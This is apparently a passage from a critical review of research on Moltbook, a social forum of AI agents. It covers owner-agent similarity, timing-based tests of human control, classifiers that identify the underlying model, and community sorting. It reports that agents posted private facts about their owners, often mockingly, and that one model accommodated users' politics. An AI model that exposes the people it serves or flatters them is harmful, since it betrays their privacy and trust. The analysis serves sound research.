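The appendices include checks for the number of tweets and agent posts, neither of which changed the results much. They include no controls for language, owners with several agents, or the underlying model, which the profile data did not record.

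Owners with several agents are probably a minor problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, and only eight of those accounts were linked to more than one.

Much of the measured similarity between owners and agents could come from shared language. The word lists are in English, and the cleaning step deletes characters that English doesn't use. If a Japanese owner's agent posts in Japanese, both score near zero on most word counts, so the pair looks alike. Suppose that in 10% of pairs, both the owner and the agent write in another language. In the remaining 90%, half of the owners and half of the agents use a word such as "they", independently of each other. The correlation across all pairs would be 0.09, above the study's median.

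An agent that writes in its owner's language is showing owner influence, so the result would still be valid. But many of the 37 significant features could then reflect the unremarkable fact that agent and owner share a language, rather than any similarity in tone or values. Shared language would also produce coherence across traits. Repeating the analysis with only English-language pairs would show whether shared language explains these results.

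The comparison also leaves open whether agents influenced their owners' tweets. Luo and colleagues treat this influence as "structurally ruled out", but they kept tweets written after the agents were created. An owner who tweets twice a day would have written all ten tweets after the last agent post in the data. Some owners were surely tweeting about their new agents. The filter for claim messages removes only tweets that contain all three words "claiming", "agent" and "moltbook", so a tweet quoting an agent's post would stay in. Since the collected tweets go back to 2007, Luo and colleagues could rerun the comparison with only those from before Moltbook opened.

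### What the timing filters could check

If owners wrote their agents' posts themselves, the posts would resemble the owners' other writing for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Luo and colleagues used two filters based on posting times to find such agents. The first flags an agent that meets at least three of four conditions, among them rarely posting overnight and going silent for more than 12 hours. The second flags an agent if the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts is larger than their average. Of the 37 features, 36 remained significant after removing the agents flagged by the first filter, and 32 after removing those flagged by the second.

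Both filters need at least three posts, however, and most agents had fewer.

| | Four timing conditions | Irregular gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and removed | 942 | 2,142 |
| Checked and kept | 3,255 | 2,055 |
| Kept without a check | 6,462 | 6,462 |

The filters could assess only 4,197 agents, or 39% of the sample, and the second filter flagged 51% of those. Three-quarters of the agents that remained after the second filter had never been assessed, so the stability of the results is only weak evidence about direct posting.

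In a more useful analysis in the appendices, Luo and colleagues split the same 4,197 agents into halves by how irregular their gaps were. The regular half should contain all 2,055 agents that passed the second filter, plus 44 that failed it. In that half, 26 of the 43 features were significant, compared with 32 in the irregular half. The resemblance therefore persists among the agents that look most automated, which is evidence against direct posting as the whole explanation. But 26 was also the lowest count in any of the 36 subgroups they examined, as one would expect if owners had written some of the irregular agents' posts. The correlations in each half would be more informative than a count of significant features, which is a crude measure.

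### Private facts as evidence

Agents also reveal things about their owners. Luo and colleagues had Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, check every post for personal information about the owner that was not in the agent's bio. It flagged 6,220 posts (14.0%) with high confidence, written by 3,685 agents (34.6%). About three-quarters of these posts mentioned the owner's work, 27% a location and 2.4% health. Human checkers rejected 12% of a sample.

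A true private fact can be much stronger evidence that an agent had data about its owner than a similar style. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a match would be without the data. If half of all owners are software developers, an agent that has no information about its owner but calls them a developer will be right half the time, so a correct statement at most doubles the odds that the agent had such information. A correct statement that fits one owner in 10,000 could multiply those odds by 10,000, far more than a shared liking for question marks could.

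The examples Luo and colleagues print vary widely in this respect. One agent wrote that it sends its owner a report at 06:25 each morning with the weather for the children and the App Store ranking of the owner's ski-tracking app. If this is true, neither the model's disposition nor the owner's choice of model could have supplied these details. Another agent complained about "Every 3am anxiety spiral" and its owner's remarks on how loudly a partner breathes, which a model could write about anybody.

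Nobody checked whether the facts were true, and the human checkers judged only whether a post revealed something about the owner beyond the bio. Luo and colleagues looked more closely at three agents that had disclosed matters such as a court dispute, a child's illness and mental health treatment, none of which appeared in the owners' few tweets. They acknowledge that the models may have made some of this up. The 34.6% therefore measures apparent disclosures, most of them about jobs. The share that could identify a particular owner's data is unknown.

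Even a verified fact about the owner shows only that the owner's information reached the post. The owner may have typed the post or asked for it. If not, the content came from the owner's data, but the decision to publish it may have come from the model, which might have done the same with any owner's notes. Luo and colleagues report that 47.4% of the disclosing posts were negative or mocking, which they find hard to reconcile with owners having requested them. But the program that rated tone classed only 1.2% of posts as neutral, which seems far too few for posts that mostly mention somebody's job, so its ratings may be unreliable. Some owners may also have requested mocking posts because they enjoy a sarcastic agent.

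*Got a Secret?* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using a simulated forum. The experimenters give each agent a persona with private attributes, so they know which disclosures are accurate. They measure what agents reveal without prompting, then add controlled amounts of posts that encourage disclosure. Comparing the two can show how much the surrounding feed, rather than the private data alone, leads an agent to disclose.

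Luo and colleagues also tested whether agents disclose more when they resemble their owners more closely. An increase of one standard deviation in overall resemblance was associated with a 1.32-point rise in the chance of any disclosure. They take this as a sign that the same owner data drives both. The link is fragile, however. After they removed the 2,142 agents with irregular gaps, the rise was 1.28 points with statistical controls but 0.61 points without them, and the smaller figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.227). One of the controls is how often an agent uses phrases such as "my human", and such phrases are almost part of a disclosure already.

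### Other comparisons of owners and agents

Zerhoudi and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the owner's identity has no measurable effect on the agent's behavior. They compared owners' biographies with those of their agents and found an average overlap of 1.9%, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts. Owners' biographies used terms such as "founder" and "crypto", while agents' used "helpful" and "AI assistant".

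The 1.9% overlap can't support that. Low figures are normal for short texts, since two ten-word biographies that share one word overlap by only about 5%. Zerhoudi and colleagues also give no figure for random pairs, so it is unclear whether 1.9% is more than chance. And 71.1% of the owners had no biography on X. The two studies are compatible, because an owner and an agent can have very little in common and still have slightly more in common than strangers do. Zerhoudi and colleagues did find one direct trace of owners in the agents' names, 10.8% of which echoed the owner's X handle.

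In a later study, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) measured how varied and distinctive agents' writing was over nearly five months, then interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Owners of the more distinctive agents described giving them material from their own interests and experiences. This is consistent with owner influence, but Lai and colleagues chose the agents for their novelty, and owners who seek novelty may also choose unusual models.

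Neither study repeats the 43-feature comparison on new data. Lai and colleagues' data could support a better comparison, because they identified 2,525 agents with a traceable owner and at least four usable weeks of writing. It would also show whether agents' resemblance to their owners lasts. Lai and colleagues found that agents' writing became less varied and slightly more alike over the weeks, so a comparison from the forum's first six days may not describe later behavior.

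### Recognizing the model from its text

If researchers could identify an agent's model from its posts, they could compare owners whose agents run on the same model. Models leave strong traces in their writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five commercial models and trained a classifier to tell them apart, a task where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

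| Text that the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, without the words | 73.1% |
| Summarized by another model | 58.1% |

These results suggest that a persona would not erase the traces completely. But Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of altered text, and a classifier trained on ordinary responses might do much worse on posts by an agent whose owner told it to write like a pirate. The instructions that Sun and colleagues added to prompts concerned length and formatting, and they lowered accuracy among four open models from 96.3% to 93.0% and 91.4%. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) presents a classifier for models assigned to write as political advocates, which is closer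 to the case of personal agents. But roles designed by researchers vary much less than the thousands of files that owners and agents have edited themselves.

A classifier also needs training data from every candidate model. When Sun and colleagues left the model Grok out of the training data, the classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Accuracy was only 59.8% for four sizes of the open model Qwen, where guessing would give 25%.

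That weakness matters on Moltbook, where Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 1.5% of agents named a model in their bio and 89% of those named Claude. If the same were true of all agents, a classifier would mostly have to distinguish between versions of Claude, which is where it is likely to do worst. The bios are also a poor source of training examples, because they would provide about 1,600 labeled agents, with fewer than 200 for all other models combined.

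A classifier trained on so few agents might also learn to recognize particular agents instead of their underlying models, because each agent's writing is distinctive. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports that a classifier identified individual Moltbook agents from their writing with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for Reddit users. To check for this problem, researchers would have to test their own classifier on agents that were not in its training data.

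The most serious problem is circularity, because the classifier infers the model from the agent's style, which owners may be influencing. Suppose every agent runs on the same model, and terse owners make their agents terse. A classifier that associates terse writing with a different model would sort the terse agents into one group and the wordy ones into another. A researcher would then find no resemblance between agents and their owners within either group, and would attribute all of the overall resemblance to owners' choice of model, even though they had all chosen the same one. Training the classifier on many personas for each model would reduce this error, as would relying on traces unrelated to the features under study. Researchers could also get the model's name from owners or server logs instead of inferring it from style.

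## Posting times and outages as signs of human control

Comparing agents with their owners only makes sense if the agents wrote the posts. A post that an owner typed gives no information about the model's disposition or about how instructions change an agent's conduct. Direct posting could matter even if it is uncommon. If one owner in seven wrote the agent's posts, a person's habits on two sites correlated at 0.5, and all other pairs were unrelated, the correlation across all pairs would be about 0.07. That is close to the median that Luo and colleagues found.

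### Who could post, and under how many names

According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a person could publish under an agent's name with an ordinary web request, so owners could post directly without breaking into anything.

In the forum's first days, outsiders could do the same. Wiz's researchers found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. It gave them the login keys of 1.5 million agents and let them edit any existing post. Moltbook fixed the last of these flaws at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz first made contact. Owners could still use their own agents' keys after the fix.

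The roughly 17,000 owners that Wiz found had an average of 88 registered agents each. Agents with the same owner may share instructions and files, so they don't provide independent evidence. Suppose a sample has 8,800 agents, 88 per owner, and the behavior of agents with the same owner has a correlation of 0.1. By Ogburn's formula for effective sample size, the sample gives about as much information on an average as 907 independent agents. Standard errors that ignored ownership would be about three times too small. A permutation test that shuffled agents individually would have the same problem.

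However, the ratio describes registrations, and most registered agents never posted. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, identified 18,651 owner accounts for the 22,020 agents that had posted by 5 February. But one person can open many X accounts. About 31% of the owner accounts had no followers, and Li found 1,448 groups of agents with nearly identical names, including 167 called "coalition_node". Profile data can't show whether one person ran such a group.

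### Regular and irregular posting

Li tried to detect human control from the timing of an agent's posts, reasoning that an agent left to its heartbeat would post at steady intervals and that an owner who stepped in would make the intervals less regular. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean.

For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the coefficient of variation is 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours also have a mean of 4, but their standard deviation is 4.64 and the coefficient is 1.16.

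Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced. In data up to 10 February, 9,838 agents had five or more posts. Of these, 15.3% posted regularly enough to count as autonomous, 54.8% posted irregularly enough to count as human-influenced, and 29.9% fell between. The other 46,094 agents, 82% of those that had posted, had too few posts to classify.

The heartbeat determines when an agent checks the forum, but not whether it posts. If an agent posts at a random fraction p of its checks, its coefficient will be about √(1 − p), so it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to count as regular. An agent that posts at one check in six, or about once a day, would score 0.91 without any human involvement.

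A change of schedule can push the score above 1. Zerhoudi and colleagues found from archived copies of Moltbook's instructions that the site shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the period Li's data covers. An agent that posted at every check for five days before the change and five days after it would score 1.24, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced even though it posted automatically.

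Interruptions also make an agent's posting times irregular. Wilson and colleagues scheduled their research agents to run every 20 minutes. When sessions ran into server or rate limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. An agent running on a laptop stops posting whenever its owner closes the lid.

Zerhoudi and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample. They examined the 100 most active agents still running in March and classed 99 as irregular, using a cut-off of 0.7. These agents typically acted every few minutes or faster, and one performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for a person to have typed them. Software often works in bursts with pauses between them, which raises the coefficient just as human interference would. A person who posted at nine every morning, by contrast, would be among the most regular authors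 on the site.

### The shutdown

Li's main evidence that timing reveals human control comes from an outage. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's account, and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted within six hours of the restart on 3 February, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-operated agents had returned first.

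But if every agent needed a person to reconnect it, a quick return after an outage shows only that the owner was paying attention. Attentive owners may also talk to their agents and adjust them more often, which could make posting irregular even if the owners never write a post.

The outage also distorts the measure, because any agent that posted before and after it has a long gap in its record. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score 1.44. Two weeks is too short for an agent on that schedule to bring its score back below 1. Li does not describe removing this gap. Agents that quit before the outage or joined after it don't have the gap, so returning agents could look less regular than the rest even if no owner had intervened.

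The 36.9% comes from the 7 February version of the paper, in which Li classified 7,807 agents with three or more posts and found 2,877 irregular. The 12 February version gives an overall figure of 54.8% but keeps 36.9% in this comparison. Measured against 54.8%, the excess among early returners falls from 51 points to 33. This comparison is also imperfect, because the 87.7% is unchanged from the earlier version too.

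The dates are doubtful too. Li's methods section dates the outage from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. If it began on 1 February, a date the introduction gives, it lasted 44 hours. Activity around 2 February conflicts with a complete shutdown in either case. The posts that Luo and colleagues collected run to 2 February, Zerhoudi and colleagues found a burst of activity around that date, and Li's own data include 101 comments from four accounts on that day.

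Li also reports that 47.9% of active agents were regular on 3–6 February, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li's explanation is that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did. This contradicts the account of the first six hours, which depends on every agent needing a new login and on human-operated agents returning first.

### Checks against content and ownership

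If irregular timing reveals human control, agents that post irregularly should also show other signs of it. Li looked for promotional language, phrases that suggest an assigned task, and forced talk about being an AI. None of this was related to timing (P = 0.20), and neither were characteristics of the owner's X account, such as having no followers (P = 0.42).

Li interprets these results as showing that the signals measure independent aspects of human involvement. For instance, an owner might have an agent post advertisements on a fixed schedule. That is possible, but then the markers can't confirm that timing measures human control. In the earlier version, both relationships were significant, and Li presented them as validation. If timing reflected only random variation, Li wrote then, "we would expect no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles". By that standard, the later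 test failed to validate the timing measure. The content markers may be at fault, since the later test relied on simple pattern matching.

| | 7 February version | 12 February version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Minimum posts per agent | 3 | 5 |
| Agents classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Regular | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Irregular | 36.9% | 54.8% |
| Timing and content markers | Related (P < 0.001) | No relation found (P = 0.20) |
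| Timing and ownership markers | Related (P < 0.001) | No relation found (P = 0.42) |
| Viral episodes judged human-seeded | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Li attributes the rise in irregular agents to a longer observation period and to leaving comments out of the calculation. The higher minimum number of posts probably also contributed. An agent with three posts has only two gaps, which can't give a coefficient above 1 by the formula used here, or above 1.41 by the other common formula. At least one substantive finding also reversed, as threads started by regular agents attracted more comments in the earlier version, while threads started by irregular agents did in the later one.

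### Six viral episodes

Li applied the method to six themes that had drawn press attention to Moltbook. For each, Li found the earliest post containing certain keywords, looked up the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of earliest author | Fall in prevalence | Li's later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
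| Crustafarianism, a crustacean-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Between (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but only four of the earliest authors had enough posts to classify. Given the overall shares in the later version, four agents drawn at random would have a 51% chance of including no regular agents and a 39% chance of including at least three irregular ones.

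The falls in prevalence don't distinguish owners' influence from the platform's either. Talk of "my human" fell further than three of the themes Li considers human-seeded, yet Li traces the phrase to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested posting about help the agent had given its human. The verdict on hostility to humans rests entirely on the fall in its prevalence, because its earliest author did not post at irregular times. A theme's share can also fall because other posts multiply. Matches for consciousness rose from 9,955 in Li's earlier data to 14,783 in the later data, even as the theme's share declined.

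The keywords were also so broad that the earliest match may have had little to do with the episode that later went viral. "Existence" counted toward consciousness, and "humans are" toward hostility. The earliest consciousness post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought this too sophisticated for "an untrained system", but agents run on trained language models, which write such posts easily. People may well have staged some of these episodes, but the timing evidence doesn't establish that they did.

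### Regular timing and the source of the content

Even a perfect measure of who triggered a post would not show where its content came from. An owner can write "promote my token" in a personality file once, and the agent may follow that instruction on schedule for weeks. Li's method would classify the agent as autonomous even though its owner set the subject of every post. A person could also write a month of posts in advance and have a script publish them at fixed intervals. Conversely, when an owner types "post something" at odd hours, the timing is irregular but the content still comes from the model and the agent's files.

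Luo and colleagues' timing filters removed 8.8% and 20.1% of their matched pairs. These figures are far lower than Li's 54.8%, mostly because the percentages are shares of different totals.

| Filter | Agents flagged | Share of agents with enough posts | Share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 7 February, coefficient above 1 | 2,877 | 36.9% | 13.1% |
| Li, 12 February, coefficient above 1 | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
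| Luo and colleagues, coefficient above 1 | 2,142 | 51.0% | 20.1% |
| Luo and colleagues, four timing conditions | 942 | 22.4% | 8.8% |

The same cut-off therefore flags about half of the agents it can assess in both the matched pairs and Li's later data. Because both studies use this cut-off and share its weaknesses, their agreement doesn't show that people wrote half of the posts. When applied to the same agents, the four conditions flag less than half as many as the cut-off does.

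Luo and colleagues also found that posts were spread almost evenly over the day, with 26.9% of them between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern time, compared with 33% for a perfectly even spread. They consider this consistent with automation, but owners live in many time zones, so posts typed by hand during waking hours could also be spread fairly evenly.

### Instruction changes and forced model changes

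Moltbook's edits to its instructions for agents also serve as natural experiments, because owners and models mostly stayed the same when the text changed. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the instruction files and identified six changes between 31 January and early March. Agents fetch these files automatically and owners have little reason to read them, so an agent that changes its conduct right after an edit probably does not have an owner typing its posts. These edits are a more direct test of whether owners type the posts than an outage that requires owners to log in.

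The best example is a redesign around 1 March, which added the instruction "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". Posts fell from about 33,900 a day to 17,600. To use this to test for direct posting, a researcher would need to measure each agent's change, since a platform total can't show which agents responded.

Other changes are harder to interpret:

- On 8 February, Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. An enforced cap restricts people and software alike, so the drop does not indicate who was posting.
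- On 14 February, Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its largest community. Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that other posts fell by about 79%, so the rule itself may have had little effect.
- The shorter heartbeat arrived on 5 February, the same day that four accounts posted about 118,000 comments, according to Li. Any before-and-after comparison of commenting across that date mixes the two events.

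Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to the model the behavior that persisted through all six changes, including agents' flattering tone and similar self-descriptions. But OpenClaw's default files and many owners' files presumably persisted too, so persistence alone doesn't show that the behavior came from the model.

A forced change of model would be more informative. A developer might withdraw a model, or block agent frameworks from using it, on a date unrelated to how any particular agent had been behaving. Suppose agents on the withdrawn model go from 30 rude replies per hundred to 18, while agents on other models go from 25 to 22 over the same weeks. The change of model would then account for a fall of 9 rude replies per hundred, if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

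A change of model could also reveal when an owner is posting directly. Models leave recognizable traces in their text, so an agent's writing should shift when its model changes, while the style of posts that the owner types should stay the same. If all the affected agents moved to the same replacement model, differences between their current models could no longer explain why they resembled their owners. Any remaining resemblance would have to come from something else, such as the owner's files, direct posting, the choice of community, or notes that the old model had left in memory.

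Researchers would need to know which model each agent used before the change, but Moltbook's profiles don't record this. Owners might also switch early if the developer announced the date, or give up their agents if the replacement cost more. Those who stayed might differ from those who left. The Moltbook shutdown and the six instruction changes were shocks to the platform, so they can't substitute for a change of model.

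## Evidence that similar agents are sorted together

Even an agent that writes all its own posts may resemble its owner because of selection, which can happen at four points.

| Point of selection | What it could explain | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts an agent | Why agents in general share certain interests | Owners with people who have no agent |
| Which model the owner picks | Why an agent resembles its own owner | Owners who use different models |
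| Which agents the owner keeps | The same resemblance, even among agents on one model | Surviving agents with abandoned ones |
| Which communities the agent joins | Why agents in a community resemble each other | An agent's writing before and after it joins |

The last two are easy to confuse with owner influence. An owner who rewrites SOUL.md to make an agent blunter has influenced it, but an owner who tries five ready-made personalities and keeps the bluntest has selected one. An owner who places an agent in a cryptocurrency community is also selecting, but if the agent chooses that community because it has notes about a portfolio, the owner's data have influenced where it posts.

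### Who adopts an agent

Surveys cover chatbot users much better than owners of personal agents. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February, found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots. Use differed far more by income and age. It rose from 41% among people with lower incomes to 66% among those with upper incomes, and fell from 66% among adults under 30 to 23% among those 65 and over.

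Bloom and Makridis (2026) report in *The Politics of AI* that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI in their jobs at least weekly in late 2025. The gap disappeared once they controlled for education, industry and occupation, so politics itself doesn't seem to explain it.

*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) comes closer to personal agents by counting agent configurations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Adoption was higher in better-paid occupations, but the ability of current AI tools to do an occupation's tasks predicted adoption better than wages and education together (adjusted R² of 0.44 against 0.35).

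Adoption can't explain why agents resemble their own owners more than other agents' owners, because everyone in that comparison has adopted an agent. But if most people who adopt agents work in technology, their files may lead most agents to write about technology, and a researcher could mistake this for the model's disposition. When owners are similar, the correlation between owners and agents also tends to be lower, even if each owner has just as much influence.

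### Which model the owner picks

The largest measured difference between users of different models is in income. In March and April 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked Americans which AI services they had used in the past week.

| Service | Users in the sample | From households earning $100,000 or more | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 201 | 79.8% | 75.2% to 84.4% |
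| Microsoft Copilot | 590 | 63.7% | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| ChatGPT | 1,611 | 60.3% | 58.2% to 62.3% |
| Grok | 221 | 56.2% | 50.6% to 61.8% |
| Google Gemini | 1,105 | 55.9% | 53.4% to 58.4% |
| Meta AI | 359 | 36.5% | 32.3% to 40.7% |

About half of all American adults live in such households. Some services also have more male than female users. In Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026), 11% of men and 4% of women used Grok, and 9% of men and 4% of women used Claude, while 44% of both men and women used ChatGPT.

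Political differences in familiarity with AI models and use of them look small and are poorly measured. In *Who Knows Generative AI?* (2026), from the market-research firm EMI, 18% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats were very or extremely familiar with Grok, and 19% of each with Claude. In EMI's *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT. But EMI draws its respondents from several panels, and familiarity with ChatGPT ranged from 26% in one panel to 55% in another. The mix of panels could easily explain gaps of three to five points between the parties.

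The figures on occupation come from the companies themselves. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an Anthropic report in which computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude conversations in February 2026, and OpenAI's finding that over 70% of consumer ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 had nothing to do with work. Claude probably attracts more technical users than ChatGPT, but the two companies used different categories and periods, so we can't calculate the size of the difference. On taste, eMarketer's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* cites web-traffic data linking Claude users with education and employment sites and Gemini users with technology and gaming, but doesn't give the size of these associations.

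These gaps can be converted into correlations between owners' traits and their choice of model. If equal numbers of owners used Claude and ChatGPT, and their incomes matched the Epoch AI figures, high income would correlate with using Claude at about 0.21. With Meta AI in place of ChatGPT, the correlation would be 0.44. If familiarity stands in for use, being Republican would correlate with using Grok instead of Claude at only about 0.05. By the earlier arithmetic for selection through model choice, an owner-model correlation of around 0.25 could produce an owner-agent correlation typical of the data from Luo and colleagues.

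Luo and colleagues did not measure income, though. If a writing habit correlated with income at 0.3, and had no other link to the choice of model, its correlation with using Claude would be about 0.06. On Moltbook the link may be weaker still. If 89% of agents ran on Claude, as among the few that named a model, and the rest on ChatGPT, the correlation between income and using Claude would fall from 0.21 to 0.15, because owners would vary less in their choice of model. So selection by model probably contributes to the resemblance, but the known differences between users don't show that it could produce most of it. The people who run OpenClaw agents may also differ from ordinary chatbot users in ways these surveys miss.

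A model can also respond differently to different owners. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested this with scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed before asking the same questions. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused most users but engaged more with conservatives, without accommodating them. A conservative owner who picks Grok might therefore get a conservative agent partly because of the model they chose and partly because it reacts to their politics. The version also matters, since Grok 3 accommodated liberal users on abortion and Grok 4.3 did not.

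### How Moltbook's communities changed

The most detailed evidence of sorting concerns the communities that agents post in. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3.1 million posts and 1.7 million comments by about 179,000 agents from 27 January to 6 May. They concluded that communities develop their own ways of writing because suitable agents join and stay, and that the agents don't adapt.

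The study covered 42 communities that had at least 50 agents, 500 posts and eight active weeks, and a minimum level of commenting. It excluded Moltbook's catch-all community, "general", where 155,566 agents had posted. The sample had 377,018 posts, about 12% of the total.

To measure convergence, the researchers turned each post into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. For each community, they averaged the similarity between every pair of posts each week and fitted a straight line through the weekly averages. A rising line means the community's posts are becoming more alike. Twelve of the 42 communities converged significantly, eight diverged significantly, and 22 showed no clear trend. On average, similarity within a community rose by 0.004 a week, while similarity in a random sample of posts from all 42 communities fell by 0.003 a week.

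Communities' vocabularies also became more different from one another. Li, Han and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how often communities used the 10,000 most common words. The measure is zero when two communities use every word equally often and rises as their word frequencies diverge. Its average over all 861 pairs of communities rose from 0.39 in the first week to 0.52 in the last.

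Both measures can change without any change in how agents write. The convergence measure averages the similarity between posts, including posts by the same agent. Suppose two posts have a similarity of 0.6 if the same agent wrote them and 0.3 if different agents did. If ten agents write ten posts each, the average is 0.33. If eight of them leave and the other two write 50 posts each, it rises to 0.45. The vocabulary measure tends to rise when communities have fewer posts, because small samples differ more by chance. If two communities each used 100 words in a week, drawn at random from the same 1,000, they would have only about nine in common. Li, Han and colleagues did not equalize the number of words, and posting on Moltbook fell sharply around 1 March.

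The dates are also unclear. The weeks are numbered 5 to 22 of the calendar year, which would extend to the end of May, but 100 days from 27 January cover only 15 calendar weeks.

### The case for sorting

Li, Han and colleagues ran three analyses to find out why some communities converged.

**Agents that stayed.** If agents gradually picked up a community's style, long-standing agents should have converged most. To test this, the trends were recalculated using only agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks, and 31 communities had enough of them. Most of the trends were flat or negative, and no community that had converged overall showed significant convergence among its long-standing agents.

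Across 21,849 pairs of a newcomer and a community, the newcomer's first post there had a mean similarity of 0.47 to the average of the community's posts at the time, compared with 0.34 for the same post and a random other community. On average, first posts were more similar to the community they appeared in than to a random other one in 41 of the 42 communities.

Among 12,140 agents, the half whose posts more closely matched their community's average stayed active for a mean of 3.69 weeks, compared with 3.40 weeks for the other half. The more typical agents also wrote more posts a week (8.1 compared with 6.8).

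The first analysis is good evidence against slow adaptation over months, although smaller samples make real trends harder to detect. But a language model may adapt quickly. Moltbook's agents are told to read the feed first, so an agent could pick up a community's style minutes before its first post.

The gap that Li, Han and colleagues found could arise without any sorting. Suppose that every agent's posts would normally have a similarity of 0.34 to any community, but that reading a community's latest posts immediately raises this to 0.47. Newcomers would show the same gap, and long-standing agents would show no trend because they adapted on their first day. The figures would fit equally well if agents had always written that way and chose a community to match.

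Much of the gap may also reflect the subject of a single post. An agent that writes about a software vulnerability will probably post it in the cybersecurity community, where the gap was 0.34. The same agent may later write about music and post that in the music community. Li, Han and colleagues tried to rule out a topic effect using the agents' public descriptions. Similarity between the description and the community explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well first posts matched, and the gap was still 0.10 among agents with generic descriptions. But a one-line description is a poor guide to the subject of a particular post, so this check leaves most of the topic effect in place.

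Even if newcomers are sorted into communities of similar agents, those communities need not converge. Newcomers would make a community converge only if they were closer to its average than the agents already there, but the analysis compares them with other communities. Communities with a larger share of late arrivals converged less. In the fastest-converging community, named after the digital currency USDC, only 2% of the 1,209 agents first posted in the second half of the period. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that a stable core helps a community form its own language. This explanation may be right, but it gives newcomers a smaller role.

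The retention difference is also small, at about two days. If equal numbers of typical and untypical agents joined and stayed for the average times reported, typical agents would make up 52% of the active agents at any moment. They would write about 56% of the posts, mostly because they post more often. The link between typicality and posting frequency may be partly circular, because the researchers compared each post with a community average that included the same agent's other posts. An agent that wrote half of a small community's posts in a week would look typical largely because its own posts resembled each other.

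An agent may also stop posting because its owner switched it off, lost interest or ran out of money. If owners keep agents whose posts they like, their choice is the third kind of selection. If busy owners neglect their files and abandon their agents, the files could explain why less typical agents disappear sooner. The data do not record who ended an agent's activity or why.

None of these comparisons holds the owner or the model fixed. If traders' agents already match a cryptocurrency community when they join it, the study can't show whether the owners' files, their choice of model or their choice of community was responsible. Evidence that agents are sorted into communities therefore does not establish that owners are sorted to agents.

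The conclusion that sorting outweighs adaptation thus holds only for gradual adaptation by long-standing agents. In a stronger test, researchers could take agents that post in several communities, randomly assign each one to read one community's feed or another's, and then have it write on a fixed subject. Random assignment would balance the agents' owners, models and files, so any difference between the two groups would come from what the agents had just read.

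### Whether agents change through contact

An earlier study looked for change in individual agents. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February, the forum's first 12 days. They converted posts into numbers with the same language model as Li, Han and colleagues, and ran three tests:

- **Drift.** They split the posts of each agent with ten or more into an early and a late half and compared the averages. Most agents changed modestly, in no common direction, and were as likely to move away from the forum's overall average as toward it.
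- **Votes.** They took an agent's posts in blocks, for example of ten, and checked whether the next block moved toward the highest-scoring 30% and away from the lowest-scoring 30%. The results were centered on zero and almost identical to those with shuffled scores.
- **Comments.** When an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with, for example, the 20 posts the agent had written before and the 20 it wrote afterward. On average the agent's writing moved no closer, and the results largely matched those for random posts from the same day.

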